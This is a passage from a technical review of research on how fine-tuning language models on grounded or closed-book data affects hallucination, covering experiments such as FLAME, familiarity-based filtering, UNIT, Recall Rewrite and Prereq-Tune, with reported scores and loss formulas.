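Lee and colleagues' data show the same trade-off. Their best results on answerable questions mostly came from synthetic data without unanswerable questions. Students trained on that data had F1 scores between 1 and 46 on three benchmarks of unanswerable questions. The scores were between 22 and 53 when the synthetic data included unanswerable questions, and between 77 and 88 when students were trained on human data.

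Scoring partly explains the gap between human and synthetic training. The benchmarks use a fixed sentence for refusals, so a sensible refusal in other words can get almost no credit. Wording is less likely to explain the difference between the two synthetic sets, although one of them had also gone through the filter for incorrect answers. On one benchmark, Llama scored 47 when its training included unanswerable questions and 4 when it did not.

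### When perfectly faithful data makes a student worse

In the experiments described so far, some of the training answers were unfaithful. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, used a task with no unfaithful training answers. Given a list of random names in the prompt, the model must return, for example, the first five whose first name starts with E. A program can check the answer exactly. Although the correct answer is always in the prompt, Orca and Vicuna, two 13-billion-parameter models, kept to names on the list less than 17% of the time.

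Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 of these examples and trained each model in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all the weights. The other left the weights alone and adjusted only a string of numbers added to the end of the system message, the general instruction that precedes a user's request. They ran both versions with and without a second set of 50,000 prompts, mostly questions about passages, on which the model had to keep giving its original answers. With this reference data, the loss was

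loss = ½ × (loss on the names task) + ½ × (change from the original answers)

They then tested the models on answering search queries from documents, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4 judged whether each response contained anything unsupported. The table gives the average percentage of responses that did.

| Training | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
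| None | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| All weights, names only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| All weights, names and reference data | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| System message, names only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message, names and reference data | 18.3% | 33.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both models much better at the names task, but it increased hallucination elsewhere in three of the four cases. Changing only the system message worked better, although for Vicuna it helped only when combined with the reference data.

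This probably happened because the models learned accidental features of a narrow task. For example, no correct list of names contained a line break, so the models used fewer line breaks in other tasks, where they are often needed. Vicuna's performance dropped the most. After fine-tuning on names alone, its clinical reports contained 99% fewer of the medical terms that appeared in the conversations.

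Picking names from a list is very different from conversation, so the result provides little evidence about varied dialogues based on prose. It is more relevant to repetitive dialogues, and a dataset built entirely from infoboxes could have similar problems. Mixing in other material is a sensible precaution, and Liu and colleagues did so by keeping all their general training examples in the second stage.

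### Questions that arrive without a passage

In all these experiments, the student had a text to consult when it answered the test questions, though for unanswerable questions the text didn't contain the answer. Some tests were even more favourable to the student. When Liu and colleagues measured how often their students attempted answerable questions, they counted only cases in which the search had found the right text.

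Real searches are less reliable. When Liu and colleagues replaced their fine-tuned retriever with the original version and kept the same student, the average score on the five benchmarks that need a search fell from 42.3 to 40.5, and the score on one of them fell from 34.0 to 27.9.

None of the experiments tested what a student does when there is no passage. It might decline, as it learned to do when a passage lacked the answer, or it might answer from memory in the confident style it learned while it had a passage to rely on. Lewis and colleagues suggest that training with documents and then answering without them could itself cause hallucination, so they kept the manual in the prompt throughout. The results are therefore most useful to developers whose assistants always search before answering, and are weak evidence about an assistant that has to answer from memory.

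## Fine-tuning with the passage removed

In closed-book training on the Howrah Bridge dialogue, the student has to produce "3 February 1943" from the question alone. The example reinforces a memory if the student learned the date in pretraining, and otherwise rewards a guess.

### How true answers can teach guessing

A student model that hasn't learned the date can lower its loss in two ways. It can memorise the date, which helps with one example, or it can learn to guess from the pattern of such answers, which helps with every similar example. The pattern is that a question about an opening gets a date, stated without hesitation, and that a twentieth-century date is likely for a large steel bridge.

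We can also use the loss formula to work out how often the student will refuse. Suppose the target answer is a refusal for a share *a* of the training questions the student can't answer. If the student can't tell which of those questions call for a refusal, it minimizes its loss by refusing with probability *a*. Simulated users mostly ask questions the passage can answer, so *a* is close to zero in grounded conversations. The student therefore learns to almost never refuse, even if every answer it imitated was true.

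Suppose a student knows 40 of 100 facts. If it guesses the other 60 and 5% of its guesses are right, it gains three correct answers and 57 wrong ones.

| Student | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when it doesn't know | 43 | 57 | 0 | −14 |
| Declines when it doesn't know | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The guesser scores three points higher than the other student on a test that counts only right answers. But on Artificial Analysis' measure, the guesser's hallucination rate is 100% and the other student's is zero.

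The second student is possible only if a model can roughly distinguish facts it has learned from facts it hasn't. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found some sign of this in small models trained from scratch on invented biographies. The models gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in their training data, but they were less confident than when answering about people who were. These errors appeared as soon as the models began to learn facts, before any fine-tuning. Closed-book training may therefore strengthen a tendency that begins in pretraining.

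### The FLAME experiment

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether more factual training answers make a student more factual. They chose biographies because Wikipedia covers public figures well and most facts about a person are not open to debate. The student, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on biographies of 500 people and then wrote biographies of 183 others, which the researchers scored with FActScore.

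The base model wrote two versions of the training biographies. For one, it wrote from memory after seeing a few examples. For the other, it also received documents that a retriever had found, but the student never saw those documents.

| Model | Training biographies | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
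| Base model with retrieval | None | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned | The base model's own | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned | Retrieval-based | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference-trained | Pairs of its own | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference-trained | Retrieval-based preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The student fine-tuned on the more factual biographies was less factual than the other, but the gap is small (35.7 against 37.9). If individual biographies typically score about 20 points above or below the average, an average over 183 of them is uncertain by roughly three points either way. A safer conclusion is that the student did not benefit from the 16-point advantage of the retrieval-based biographies.

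The last two rows differ far more. They come from *direct preference optimization*, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). For each pair, the loss is

loss = − log σ( β × [ log (p(y⁺ | x) ÷ p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) ÷ p₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the student gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the student makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before this stage.

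What the student learns therefore depends on how the two answers differ. When both came from the base model and FActScore picked the better one, the student could learn to favour things it tended to get right. When the preferred biography came from retrieval and the rejected one from memory, one consistent difference was that the preferred biography contained details the model could not recall. Training pushed the student towards answers with such details, and it produced 34.9 wrong facts per biography. The 18-point gap between the two versions is too large to attribute to chance, though they also differ in whether FActScore selected the pairs.

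Using grounded conversations as preferred answers and the student's own answers as rejected ones would set up the same comparison. Wiki-Chat and RefGPT contain no rejected answers, so the small gap is the relevant one for ordinary fine-tuning on them. The retrieval-based biographies also weren't reliably true. On the test people, the base model with retrieval got 15.9 facts wrong for every 18.6 it got right, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of answers that are true but unfamiliar.

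### FLAME's remedy

Lin and colleagues concluded that a student should learn factual answers from its own output. They applied this to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 3,200 instructions from OpenAssistant, each with an answer written by a person. The method has two stages:

1. A model sorts the instructions by whether they need a factual answer. "Give me a brief history of coffee" does, and a story about a pig that goes to the moon doesn't. For the factual ones, the base model writes ten answers after reading five similar examples, and these replace the human answer. The other instructions keep theirs.
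2. Preference training then uses two kinds of pairs. One kind rewards following instructions. The other, for factual instructions only, prefers whichever of the student's own answers has the highest share of facts that a retrieval-based checker supports, and rejects the one with the lowest.

| Stage | FActScore, standard training | FActScore, FLAME | Wrong facts per biography, standard | Wrong facts per biography, FLAME |
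|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 44.7 | 49.5 | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| After preference training | 42.3 | 47.9 | 35.0 | 28.5 |

The method did not make the student less helpful. On 805 varied instructions, GPT-4 preferred the final FLAME model to the standard one 51.2% of the time. But the untuned base model, given five example biographies, scored 53.1 for factual accuracy. Standard fine-tuning lowered that score by 8.4 points, and FLAME's fine-tuning stage recovered a little over half of the loss.

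A retest two years later found no gain from FLAME's fine-tuning stage. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) applied that stage to Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller but newer model, with 3,468 conversation openings from OpenAssistant. They didn't retest the preference stage. On biographies, FLAME scored 33.4 and standard fine-tuning 34.1. Both scored 74.4 on WildHalu, a set of 500 subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Becker and colleagues point out that a base model's own answers can be wrong, and training on them may reinforce the errors. That risk is probably greater with a 4-billion-parameter model than with a 70-billion-parameter one.

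### Sorting facts by familiarity

FLAME varied who wrote the answers and assumed that this changed how familiar they were. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured familiarity directly. They used short questions built from facts in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in. Before fine-tuning, they asked the base model, Google's PaLM 2-M, each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

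| Group | The base model's answers |
|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most likely answer is always correct |
| Maybe known | Its most likely answer is sometimes correct |
| Weakly known | Its most likely answer is never correct, but random sampling sometimes produces the correct one |
| Unknown | It never produces the correct answer |

They called the last group unknown, and it consists of *unfamiliar facts* for the student. The training answers were correct in every group, so false statements cannot explain any harm.

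PaLM learned the unfamiliar examples much more slowly than the others, and they did little damage to its other answers until it learned them. Its accuracy on questions outside the training set then fell roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar examples it had learned, and it got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, avoided most of this loss, because at that point PaLM had learned most of the familiar examples and few of the unfamiliar ones.

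Several of these results hold for newer models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on highly known facts outside the training set. Accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts.

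| Training of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Unfamiliar facts learned | Final accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Familiar and unfamiliar facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Familiar facts only | – | 95.8% |

In the middle row, Kaplan and colleagues let training change only the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different words. The student was trained on the same unfamiliar facts but learned hardly any of them, and it kept nearly all of its earlier knowledge. Showing a student unfamiliar answers therefore seems to damage its earlier knowledge less than training it until it can reproduce them.

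Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, lost 11 to 12 points on highly known facts and 18 to 19 points on "maybe known" facts. A student model's recall is evidently easier to disturb for facts it knows less well, perhaps those about a large provincial bridge, than for facts like the capital of France.

### When early stopping comes too late

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the people it had already learned about collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Early stopping relies on the opposite order, with useful learning first and damage later. Mixing old biographies into the training data helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

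Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar problem in ordinary pretrained models. They invented 3,000 people, each with a year of birth, a year of death, a subject of study and a university. They further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half. In each variant of the experiment, they replaced all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as year of birth, with questions about people the model had not been trained on.

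Accuracy on the replaced attribute fell by about half, even though the model had learned the tested facts beforehand. For year of birth, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. The average drop was about as large after one pass through the training data as after 20, so stopping early would not have helped much. Accuracy on the other attributes barely changed, but accuracy on real questions from Wikidata fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

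The most useful result for someone assembling a dataset is how accuracy changes when familiar and unfamiliar examples are mixed. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the examples for one attribute with unfamiliar ones. When they kept the remaining familiar examples, accuracy declined slowly until the unfamiliar ones dominated. When they removed the familiar examples, so that every example of the attribute was unfamiliar, accuracy dropped sharply even with few examples. The same pattern appeared with real Wikidata facts.

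A dataset of mostly familiar facts can therefore still do harm. Suppose a student knows most of the facts in a set of infobox conversations about cities, rivers and politicians, but the only questions about passenger numbers concern small railway stations. Every passenger number would be new to the student, and a developer who checked only the overall share of unfamiliar facts would miss this. The developer could instead count the familiar facts for each infobox label and add well-known examples where there are none.

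The order of the training data also matters, as it did for Sultan and colleagues' open-book students. Dang and colleagues trained a student on unfamiliar facts, then on a smaller set of familiar ones. When the familiar facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy was close to that of a student trained only on familiar facts, and well above that of a student trained on the same data in random order. Training on unfamiliar facts had evidently not erased what the student already knew.

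### Larger models

A larger student knows more, so the same encyclopedia contains fewer unfamiliar facts for it. Those that remain can still do serious damage, even in a model with 32 billion parameters. When Dang and colleagues repeated their experiment with other models, accuracy on the replaced attribute fell by 50% in Llama 3.2 1B, 81% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B (a drop from 50% to 25% counts as 50%). They trained the two larger models for only one pass and at a lower learning rate, so we can't tell from these results how the damage grows with size.

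*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) extends the tests to Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on factual questions asked without a passage peaked after training on only 240 examples, and more data often lowered it. With 1,920 examples, results depended heavily on how well the model already knew the facts. Conversations teach much besides facts, so 240 would be too low a limit for a set like Wiki-Chat, but the result suggests that adding examples is a poor way to improve factual recall.

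The largest models may have stored even the facts that seem unfamiliar to them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and separated facts that a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the benchmark but still failed to recall many of them, especially obscure ones. Reasoning before answering helped the models recall a substantial fraction of the facts they had otherwise missed.

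Gekhman and colleagues' test would classify some of those stored facts as unknown, because it is based on what the model can produce. Training on a stored fact might improve recall instead of encouraging a guess, which would make closed-book conversations less harmful for a very large student model. None of the experiments here separates the two cases, and none fine-tunes a model as large as the leading ones of late 2026. Those leading models still guess at high rates on Artificial Analysis' questions, so size has not removed the problem, but the results don't show whether fine-tuning caused it.

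### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues doubt that learning to guess explains these results. They argue that if fine-tuning simply taught a student always to answer, all unfamiliar facts should do about equal harm. To test this, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The student learned all the new facts in both cases.

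With a million new facts, the name-like places cost the student 39 points of accuracy on real places. The random identifiers cost it no more than four points. With 10,000 new facts, Kaplan and colleagues also tried names that mixed the two styles:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
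| Name with two random parts | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random part | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like throughout | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation is interference. In a simplified model of memory, a place has an internal representation k, a list of numbers that the network uses to look up the answer. When the student learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the same update changes its answer for Milan by

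change for Milan = learning rate × effect on the answer × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

The last term measures how much the two representations overlap. Bergadena resembles a city, so the update also pushes Milan towards Greece. The random identifier overlaps much less with Milan and has little effect on it.

*Self-distillation*, which targets this interference, also worked. It adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever the student's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The student still learned nearly all the unfamiliar facts, but lost only about 2 points on known ones instead of 15.

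Dang and colleagues explain the damage somewhat differently. In their models, training on unfamiliar facts reduced attention to the name in the question, and the damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording, regardless of meaning. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed stable in their small models and traced the damage to the layers that store facts. The mechanism remains unsettled, but under either account, unfamiliar facts should do the most harm to knowledge that resembles them in some way.

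These findings challenge guessing as an explanation for lost knowledge, but they are weaker evidence of what a student does when it never had the knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tested questions that the base model could already answer. A student could retain all of those answers and still invent dates for railway stations it has no knowledge of.

The two kinds of harm can also add up. If the guessing student in the 100-fact example lost 15% of the 40 facts it knew, it would know 34. If it guessed the other 66 at the same 5% success rate, it would get about 37 answers right in total and 63 wrong.

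### A test that allowed refusals

Becker and colleagues came closer to testing the guessing argument on realistic training data. They took answers from OpenAssistant, split them into claims, and asked Qwen 3 4B's base model five questions about each factual claim, asking each question twice. A claim counted as familiar if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. They built three training sets, in which all, half and none of the factual claims were familiar, respectively. The sets shared the same prompts, and each had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

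The table shows how the three students responded when asked for 500 biographies. The supported claims come only from the biographies they wrote.

| Familiar share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three students were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other answers were limited to information it had learned before fine-tuning went on to refuse often. This fits the guessing argument well. The first set trained the student to state information it had already learned and to decline some questions about the rest. The other two sets also trained it to state information it hadn't learned, so the refusals no longer followed a pattern it could use.

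The cautious student made about 1,600 fewer supported claims than the student trained on half familiar claims, but also about 4,000 fewer unsupported ones. The claims in the biographies it did write were also more reliable, so the improvement did not come only from declining to write some of them. On WildHalu the effect was smaller, with 84.7% of claims supported compared with 78.7% and 79.0%.

Going from a half-familiar training set to a fully unfamiliar one made almost no difference, which is hard to reconcile with damage that rises in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts. The training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the fully familiar set and 12.6 in the fully unfamiliar one, and the comparison covers only one model and one dataset. Still, of these experiments, it most closely matches the situation of a developer with a set of assistant conversations,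 because the unfamiliar claims appeared in ordinary answers and the student could decline.

### What changes in a Wikipedia dialogue

These experiments used biographies, short questions and the openings of conversations. None used multi-turn conversations generated from Wikipedia passages, and Becker and colleagues say that multi-turn dialogue still needs testing.

Earlier turns could supply some facts after the passage is removed. In the Howrah dialogue, the first answer mentions the Hooghly River, so if a later question asks which river the old pontoon bridge crossed, the student can find the answer in the conversation. Facts therefore lack support in the context mainly when they first appear. Training on later answers partly resembles open-book training, with the assistant's earlier statements as the text. This could teach the student to stay consistent with itself, which is useful if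 the earlier statement was right but harmful if it was a guess.

The share of facts that are new to the model also matters, but neither RefGPT nor Wiki-Chat measured it. Becker and colleagues' figures for OpenAssistant give a rough comparison: 79.4% of the factual claims in those human-written answers were already part of Qwen 3 4B's knowledge. If the same share held for a Wikipedia dialogue with 20 facts, about four would be new to the model. Dialogues based on articles about minor bridges and provincial politicians would probably contain more.

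The form of the conversations may also affect how far the damage spreads. Questions based on infoboxes repeat the same few wordings across thousands of similar names. Both Kaplan's and Dang's accounts predict the most interference under these conditions. Wiki-Chat's longer and more varied conversations might spread the damage less, but each answer contains more facts that could be new to the student.

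More varied instruction data did less damage in the one comparison available. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers that only sometimes contain facts. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below the base model's accuracy. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above the base model's. A developer who mixes Wikipedia dialogues with other material might see losses closer to those with Alpaca than to the 15-point loss in the experiment with isolated facts.

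Later training can also change how often a student declines, so one that guesses after closed-book fine-tuning won't necessarily still guess when it reaches users. Becker and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, released from successive stages of its training. The copy made after supervised fine-tuning declined 9 of 500 requests for biographies, and 30.7% of the claims in the biographies it wrote had support. The copy made after preference training declined 200. The copy made after a further stage of reinforcement learning declined 229, and 51.8% of its claims had support.

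## Matching the training answers to what the model already knows

If unfamiliar facts teach a student to guess, a developer can limit closed-book training to claims the student already recalls. The source passage doesn't identify those claims. It shows only that a claim has support, and as Becker and colleagues point out, a claim can have support and still be new to the student, or the reverse. Suppose a student has learned the outline of the Howrah Bridge's history but not the opening date:

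| | The student recalls it | The student doesn't recall it |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports it** | "It crosses the Hooghly River." | "It opened on 3 February 1943." |
| **The passage doesn't support it** | "The government held no formal opening." | "Its builders used 40 cranes." |

A faithfulness filter removes the bottom row but leaves the opening date in the training data. Only a test of the student would show that the date is a problem.

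RefGPT has no such test, since the title filter that Yang and colleagues used measures the generator's familiarity with a subject, not the student's.

### Asking the student about each claim

Becker and colleagues' familiarity test, which asks the base model five questions, each twice, is part of a method they call Recall Rewrite. GPT-5-mini splits an existing answer into claims, writes the questions and judges the replies. It then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

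One OpenAssistant answer correctly puts dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of Qwen 3 4B's replies gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewritten answer therefore leaves out the 85% figure, which a check against Wikipedia would have kept.

The test also rejects some things the student knows. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten replies gave the right year, but the questions also asked for the city, and the claim failed because replies to three questions named the wrong city. Of the 8,199 claims that failed, 19% had no contradicting replies but failed because too few replies clearly matched the claim. Infobox facts might suit the test better than prose, since each row leads to one narrow question.

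Familiarity is also a matter of degree, so the developer has to choose a cut-off. The default rule kept 79.4% of the factual claims. A stricter rule, which required both replies to at least three questions to support the claim, kept 53.6%. It raised the supported share of claims in the student's biographies from 43.9% to 49.8% but did not improve results on WildHalu.

Testing 3,468 answers cost $44 in GPT-5-mini fees, or about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, testing the roughly 566,000 answers in Wiki-Chat would cost about $7,200, plus the computing time for the student's replies. Many developers could afford that, though Becker and colleagues consider the method too expensive for large instruction sets.

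Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, score whole examples instead of individual claims. They sample several answers from the student, group those with the same meaning, and find the group that the training answer fits. An example scores well if that group is large and the samples agree. Selecting by this familiarity score alone made students worse at following instructions, so they added a quality score. A student trained on the best 5% of Alpaca had a FActScore of 50.3, compared with 42.4 for one trained on the whole set. But three other selection methods, none designed to measure familiarity, reached about 48 with 5% of the data, so most of the gain may come from using a small, selected set.

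Dropping whole examples could work for short infobox exchanges. A Wiki-Chat conversation with 640 words of answers will usually contain something new to the student, so few would be kept. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) offers a compromise by keeping the examples but varying how strongly each one counts in training, according to how often the student already answers it correctly.

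### Cutting the most uncertain quarter

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, estimate familiarity without asking any questions. Their method, UNIT, uses the probabilities that the student gives to the words of the training answer. At each token, an entailment model compares the student's most likely alternatives with the original and sorts them into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that do neither. Then

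certainty at a token = probability of the same meaning ÷ (probability of the same meaning + probability of a contradiction)

uncertainty of a claim = 1 − the product of the certainties at all its tokens

Suppose the claim is "The bridge opened in 1943". After "in", the student assigns a probability of 30% to "1943", 20% to other years, and 50% to words such as "February" that neither confirm nor contradict the year. The calculation leaves out the 50% because it reflects uncertainty about phrasing rather than about the year. The certainty at that token is therefore 30 ÷ (30 + 20), or 60%. If the certainty at every other token is 100%, the uncertainty of the claim is 40%.

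UNIT ranks all the claims in the dataset, cuts the most uncertain quarter, and has another model rewrite each answer from its remaining claims. If none of an answer's claims remain, an apology replaces it. The choice of a quarter is arbitrary. If the student model's existing knowledge covered every claim in the dataset, a quarter would still be cut. If it covered only half, at least a third of the remaining claims would be new to the model.

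Wu and colleagues tested this on LFRQA, a set of long answers that people wrote to questions in seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. Their truthfulness score works like FActScore. For informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a baseline model and ignored whether either was true. The score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties. These are the results with all of LFRQA:

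| Student | Training answers | Biographies: truthfulness | Biographies: informativeness | WildHalu: truthfulness | WildHalu: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 50.15 | 15.60 | 73.77 | 18.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UNIT | 70.54 | 10.00 | 88.87 | 10.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Original | 49.55 | 47.50 | 80.60 | 39.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | UNIT | 54.40 | 39.70 | 83.05 | 45.20 |

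On biographies, Llama gained 20.39 points in truthfulness but lost 5.6 in informativeness, more than a third of its original informativeness score. Qwen gained only 4.85 points in truthfulness, probably because the larger model had already learned more of what the answers contained.

The informativeness score is only one judge's preference. Becker and colleagues' comparison of methods on Qwen 3 4B instead counts how many correct facts a reader loses. These are their results for 500 biographies, with the last column calculated from the two before it. Evidence Rewrite, in the third row, starts from the student's own answers, as FLAME does, but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.

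| Training answers | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | about 9,000 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | about 2,000 |

UNIT removed almost a third of the unsupported claims while losing practically nothing of value to the reader. Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of them but also lost half of the supported ones, mostly by not writing about people at all. That loss might be justified for a medical assistant, but probably not for a tool that drafts quiz questions.

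Wu and colleagues also tried keeping every claim and listing the doubtful ones in an added note. Truthfulness and informativeness stayed about the same, as intended, so the benefit depends on whether the notes flag the right claims. They measured this with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone, so flagging at random scores 50%. For Llama's biographies, the notes scored 69% at identifying claims the student was uncertain about but only 54% at identifying false ones. Even the best cut-off on the uncertainty score would have reached only 64%. UNIT's score is therefore more useful for choosing training data than for warning users.

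### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

A developer can keep unfamiliar questions in the training data and change their answers, rather than remove the material. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain why this should work. They predicted that a student model would answer any unfamiliar question with a "blind guess" based on the answers it had seen for unfamiliar questions in training.

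They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model trained on the second set shifted towards B and C, whatever the right answer was. On familiar questions, both models still favoured the right answer.

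A second test used short trivia questions and three sets of training answers:

| Training answers | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions | Mostly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture, no more cautious than on familiar questions |

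The last row matters for grounded conversations because adding a batch of refusals to Wiki-Chat would not by itself teach a student to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The refusals have to be paired with questions the student can't answer, and finding those questions requires a familiarity test. A set of refusals made for one student may therefore be wrong for another.

Rewards can have the same effect as training answers. In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues gave the student 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the student guessed, since a guess could do no worse. When "I don't know" scored zero, the student increasingly declined unfamiliar questions. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is better than zero only if p is above 60%.

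Long answers are harder to relabel, because a good one leaves out the unfamiliar details and keeps the rest. For these, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a *reward model* that scores the student's biographies. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's biographies learned to score unfamiliar details too highly, because those biographies contained many true details that it couldn't verify. This didn't happen when they trained a second reward model on biographies from its own base model, where unfamiliar details were mostly wrong. The share of true facts was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with the GPT-3.5-based reward model and 64% with the second. Grounded conversations also contain many true but unfamiliar details, so they would be a risky source of examples for a reward model.

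Trained refusals don't cover every kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that have little connection with what a model knows about the subject from those based on real associations with it. A Llama model given refusal training on unconnected errors declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to errors from real associations. Qwen's 27% for dark matter looks like an error from a real association, since the figure does belong to dark matter. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that trained abstention carries over poorly to other subjects and that later fine-tuning can weaken it.

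Students can also refuse too often. On a benchmark of questions about invented concepts, Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite student declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 44% for the standard student. But 29% of its refusals were on answerable questions, compared with 21% of the standard student's.

### Teaching the facts before the task

Cutting or relabelling claims leaves less material to train the student on. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025; not the Liu of ChatQA) keep the unfamiliar facts but teach them separately. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two thin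 matrices of width 16 hold about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can remove them at any time.

Prereq-Tune has three steps:

1. Split the training answers into single statements, paraphrase each one several times, and train a knowledge adapter on them.
2. Freeze the knowledge adapter and train a skill adapter on the actual task, such as writing biographies.
3. Remove the knowledge adapter and use the model with the skill adapter alone.

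By the second step, the student has already learned the facts, so the skill adapter can learn to state facts the rest of the model contains rather than to guess.

The facts don't have to be true, because they are removed along with the knowledge adapter. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people based on real Wikipedia biographies. They then trained several knowledge adapters on different facts about the same person. One might contain only a birth year and another only a birthplace. A single skill adapter had to write the biography that matched whichever knowledge adapter was in place, so it couldn't succeed by memorising one answer.

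Prereq-Tune was compared with other methods on Llama 3 8B. It used only invented data for biographies and medical subjects, and a mixture of invented and real data for short questions.

| Training | Biographies: claims supported | Claims per biography | Medical subjects: claims supported | Short questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, real data | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
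| Standard, familiar subjects only | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| Invented data without the first step | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

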